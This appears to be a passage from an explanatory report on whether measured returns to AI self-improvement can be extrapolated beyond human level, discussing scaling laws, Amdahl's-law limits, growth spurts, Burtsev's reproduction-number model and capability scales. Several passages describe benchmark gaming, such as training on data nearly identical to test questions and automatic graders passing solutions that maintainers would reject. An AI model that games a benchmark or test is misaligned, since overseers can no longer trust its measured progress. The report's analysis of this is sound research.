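An experiment can measure the returns only for the systems it tests, but the main worry is about later systems that do research better than any person. If the returns follow a regular pattern, researchers can use measurements of weak systems to predict the returns for strong ones. If the pattern changes near human level, today's result could be badly wrong a few generations later, whether it is reassuring or alarming.

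### The argument from scaling laws

Millidge hoped to measure the returns in small models because the exponents of scaling laws stay nearly constant over many orders of magnitude. He inferred from this in *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML* that the returns to self-improvement are probably about constant around human level too, which would make a sudden rise just above that level unlikely, though not impossible.

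Scaling laws mostly describe how well models predict text, which is a different regularity from the returns to self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues note that scaling laws for reinforcement learning are still largely unpublished. Prediction error can also fall smoothly while performance on particular tasks changes abruptly. As described earlier, only models with around 70 billion parameters clearly benefited from checking their own sudoku solutions. GPT-4 also got better results from rewriting its own improver, while weaker models got worse results.

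A commenter on Millidge's post objected that the returns may follow different curves in the subhuman, near-human and superhuman ranges, at least for some tasks. Millidge concedes much of this in a footnote. In noughts and crosses, extra intelligence doesn't help once a player can always force a draw, so the returns depend on the problem as well as on the system. He also assumes that the returns fall below one at some very high level of intelligence. But he wanted to know their value from near human level to slightly above it, which is a much shorter extrapolation.

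Human level matters in AI research because it is roughly where people stop being necessary, even though it has no special place in a scaling law.

### Why the measured returns may be too low

While people still do part of the work, they limit how much AI can speed up the whole. If AI does half the tasks instantly, the research goes at most 2 times as fast. The limit rises to 4 times at three quarters of the tasks, 10 times at 90 percent, and 100 times at 99 percent. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. As a contributor to the forum discussion *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* put it, a chain "can’t be as strong as its strongest link", so a very strong skill in one area cannot make up for a missing one elsewhere.

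These limits assume that research needs every task in fixed proportions. In practice, more of one kind of work can partly replace another. A laboratory that can afford a thousand experiments needs less judgement about which ones to run. Tadepalli derives a general limit for this case:

maximum speed-up = (share of tasks only people can do)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is zero, the formula gives the limits of Amdahl's law. The table's last column uses Tadepalli's central value of 0.61.

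| Share of tasks AI can do | Limit with fixed proportions | Limit with σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 6 |
| 75% | 4 | 35 |
| 90% | 10 | 370 |

Tadepalli allows σ to be anywhere from 0 to 0.83, so nobody knows which column is closer to the truth. Both columns also assume unlimited AI labour for the automated tasks.

Measurements can mislead in the fixed-proportions case. Suppose people do the last tenth of the work at their old speed. If AI does the other nine tenths 10 times as fast as people did, research as a whole goes 5.3 times as fast. Doubling the AI's speed raises this to 6.9 times, a gain of 31 percent. But if the AI is already 100 times as fast as people, doubling its speed raises the overall speedup only from 9.2 to 9.6 times, a gain of 4 percent. An experimenter would conclude that better AI had almost stopped helping. If the next model could also do the last tenth, that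 conclusion would be wrong, because doubling the AI's speed would then double the speed of research (leaving aside any shortage of compute for experiments).

The limit may rise fairly steadily instead of disappearing all at once. Tadepalli compares METR's measurements of growth in the length of tasks AI systems can do with the distribution of lengths across 96 tasks METR has timed. Each time that length doubles, AI systems take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do. If half of the work now requires people, that share falls to 20 percent after one doubling, 8 percent after two and 3 percent after three. The fixed-proportions limit rises from 2 to 5, then to 12 and 31.

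This gives a regular pattern to extrapolate, but only under strong assumptions. The distribution of task lengths has to keep its shape at lengths that METR has not measured, and length has to be what makes a task hard for AI. People could still be making five-minute decisions about which project to fund long after AI systems can do month-long programming jobs. A fixed stock of chips also has to cover more kinds of work as the automated share grows, so research approaches the higher limit only if the AI systems come to need less compute to run.

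Past averages may also be too low because newer models seem to add more to research than older ones did. In Anthropic's test of choosing the next research step, Claude models from 2025 beat the human choice only 50 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for Mythos Preview. Models such as GPT-2 were too weak to do any useful part of the research, so an average that includes them is a poor guide to a model that can do most of it.

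### Why the measured returns may be too high

Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Tadepalli gives two examples of gains that AI companies have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data. An experiment that starts from poorly tuned code will produce many such easy gains, and the returns it measures will not last.

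Some parts of an AI system also have a limit on how much they can improve. If a kernel uses a chip at 50 percent of its maximum efficiency, no amount of intelligence can make it more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues describe how such limits can produce a growth spurt, a period in which progress meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration and then stops meeting it.

Their model has two parts, and AI can improve only one of them. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI keeps doubling the efficiency of the second.

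| Doublings of the second process | Total compute | Gain in overall efficiency from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | |
| 1 | 75 | 33% |
| 2 | 62.5 | 20% |
| 3 | 56.3 | 11% |
| 4 | 53.1 | 6% |

The AI does equally impressive work each time, but the benefit shrinks because the first process still needs its 50 units, so overall efficiency can never more than double. A forecast that assumed returns would stay at the level measured during the first doubling would soon be far too high. Progress would pick up again only if AI learned to improve the first process too.

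Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making models cheaper to run, and least where it takes many, such as designing a new architecture. Filtering pretraining data also seems to them to be a one-time gain, while companies may be able to keep using AI to help produce new data for later stages of training. Companies could therefore learn a lot by recording which kinds of improvement AI is making, as well as how many.

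AI researcher Nathan Lambert's 2026 essay *Lossy self-improvement*, published on Interconnects, gives practical reasons to expect the returns to fall. He estimates that more than 90 percent of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at anything else. Agents are good at raising a single score, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. Each extra agent also helps less, because people struggle to direct many at once and copies of the same model tend to try the same solutions. One researcher can usefully direct three or four agents, but few can direct 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 tasks a day.

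The limit on directing agents may be temporary, because a better model could do some of the directing. Lambert thinks models will run into the same problem, but he has no measurements of when. His estimate for post-training is also a judgement from experience, but it gives a reason to measure how the returns change when an agent starts from a nearly finished model instead of a raw one.

### Returns that rise and then fall

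The same loop can be subject to both kinds of error, one after the other. In the earlier example from Burtsev's model, the feedback stayed constant, so the reproduction number R only fell. When his simulations instead let χ, the share of AI's contribution that survives testing, rise with capability, R climbs to a peak before hardening brings it down.

The table gives values calculated from his formula for one of his scenarios. Capability runs from 0, where AI is today, to 1, the limit of the current approach.

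| Capability | Share χ that survives | R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 1.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.75 |

R is the same at capabilities of 0 and 0.5 but exceeds one in between, so a laboratory that measured it only at those two points would not learn that it had crossed the threshold. Measurements at 0 and 0.1 would show a steep rise, and a straight line through them would predict an R of 1.46 at a capability of 0.3, where the true value is 1.00.

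Burtsev's numbers are only illustrative, but they show that even a brief period above the threshold could matter. In this scenario, AI reaches a capability of 0.5, which he uses to represent artificial general intelligence, after 12.9 years, compared with 24 years without feedback. With feedback five times as strong, AI reaches 0.5 after 4.5 years, and going from there to 0.8, which he uses to represent superintelligence, takes less than six months instead of 72 years. R still eventually falls below one, but only after the transition.

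### Narrow and broad capability

Even if the returns stayed high, they might be confined to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, the ability to find better algorithms, from broad capability, the abilities that matter in the rest of the economy. Narrow capability could accelerate while AI's ability to run a company or a hospital improved slowly.

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that this is the likely outcome. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed thinks that AI systems become good at what they can practise. Code is a special case because the text programmers leave behind is the work itself, whereas for most other jobs the available text only describes the work. For example, Claude can write persuasive strategy advice for the board game Dominion, but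 Reed finds it isn't very good at the game.

Reed thinks simulated practice would not solve this. An automated laboratory could not tell whether its simulation of an election campaign was realistic without testing it on voters, and customers' reactions to a new product do not exist until someone offers it to them. Even in software, automatic grading is an imperfect substitute for real users. Reed cites a finding that project maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. He concludes that a system improving against benchmarks in an isolated data centre would only appear to approach superintelligence.

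In *State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects, 2025), Lambert wrote that AI companies treat popular benchmarks as training goals and pay for new training data that looks almost identical to the test questions. Rapid gains on those benchmarks may therefore not mean rapid gains elsewhere. He also doubted that progress was accelerating. Epoch AI has since found an acceleration, but found none on the kinds of tasks that companies had not trained for, which fits his argument about benchmarks.

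The main reply is that narrow advances can improve performance in other areas. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to raise benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from very few examples and to keep learning while in use. It could then learn law or management quickly on the job, without having practised them in the data centre. Reed anticipates this reply and asks how the automated researchers could tell which learning method was best without varied real problems to test the methods on.

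That difficulty is probably not decisive, and Reed's argument gives more reason to expect delay than failure. A method that learned unfamiliar games, programming languages and sciences from a few examples would be promising for other work, and a company could test it on real customers in weeks. AI companies are also not isolated, since many people already use their models for ordinary work.

This argument is also weaker against recursive self-improvement itself than against its effects on other fields. AI research takes place on computers, and AI companies have detailed records of how their staff do it. If they can check the results of that research well enough, AI's ability to do it could improve at an accelerating rate, regardless of what happened in other fields. The 2026 breakthroughs in mathematics, where computers can verify every step, are weak evidence about fields where success depends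 on other people's choices. A high return measured on training tasks is therefore not a reliable forecast for medicine or politics.

### The problem of units

We can't say whether returns rise or fall beyond human level without a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains in capability, and no such scale exists. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete 293-minute tasks half the time and that its successor, Opus 4.6, could do the same with 719-minute tasks. That step was larger in minutes than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, but it was 1.3 steps when measured in doublings. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids such extremes, but the distances between its scores depend on assuming that results on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve.

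Some conclusions about the returns change with the scale, and others do not.

| Conclusion | Depends on the capability scale? |
|---|---|
| Each gain is smaller than the one before (k below one) | Yes |
| One ECI point adds 9 percent to research effort | Yes |
| u, the response of research effort to capability, is rising | Yes |
| The product r · u · v is above or below one | No |
| An older model needs three times the budget to match a newer one | No |
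| The compute needed for a fixed result is falling faster each year | No |

The third row matters most for extrapolation, because the claim that each generation adds more to research is a claim about u. Suppose, with invented numbers, that u rises from 6 to 12 percent per ECI point while v, the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, stays at 6.5. With r at 1, the product rises from 0.39 to 0.78. If someone redraws the scale so that each recent point counts as two, u appears to stay at 6 percent while v doubles to 13, and the product still rises to 0.78.

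So a rising u is evidence of a stronger loop only if v does not fall enough to offset it. Cunningham and colleagues think v has been about constant on the ECI, because ECI scores have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. That inference would fail if better algorithms now add less capability when training compute does not also grow, as the dependence on scale described earlier suggests. Tadepalli avoids the problem in a similar way. He estimates only ratios of growth rates, in which the units cancel, because his underlying level of technology "has no natural units".

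Burtsev's measure of capability, which tracks how much cheaper a fixed set of tasks has become, works well while both the old and new systems can do them. But if the old system could not do a task at any price, the saving is infinite, and if no person can do it either, there is no cost of human work to compare with. Researchers would have to keep adding harder tasks that at least two successive systems could both do, and link the results into one scale. Errors in the links would add up, so the scale would become less reliable the further it extended beyond human level.

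### What would justify extrapolating?

*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the step from artificial general intelligence to superintelligence, proposes "recursive improvement scaling laws", which would predict later self-improvement from early results, including where it levels off. The paper describes the dynamics of self-improvement as poorly understood. Progress might stall because evaluation methods cannot keep up, or because the resources it needs grow too quickly.

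To establish such a law, researchers would need to run the two-arm experiment from the previous section on several generations of one model family. The agents should start from well-tuned code and do all the research in every round, so that changes in the share of human work do not distort the trend. The pattern should also hold for several kinds of research, including some whose results take a lot of resources to check. If R rose for kernels but stayed flat for new training methods, the most likely explanation would be a growth spurt.

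Even a clean trend would support only a short extrapolation. Suppose R is 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 over four generations, each with a standard error of 0.1. A straight line predicts 0.8 for the next generation, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.56 to 1.04. Three generations ahead, it predicts 1.0, with an interval of about 0.6 to 1.4, which covers everything from clearly fading gains to strong acceleration. These intervals also assume that the true pattern is a straight line, and Burtsev's example shows that this assumption can be badly wrong.

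The best test of the line would be to publish its prediction for the fifth generation before measuring it. Several correct predictions in a row, including some made as people dropped out of the work, would be good evidence that returns do not change abruptly near human level. A new approach to AI could still break the pattern, as reasoning models did in 2024.

No one has published a series of this kind. In a research note for METR (2026), two members of Cunningham's group list several reasons an acceleration might fade, including skills that apply only to some algorithms or only to research, and shortages of data and compute. They do not find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Until several generations have been measured, a value of R below one offers some reassurance about the next model, but much less about the third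 or fourth after it.
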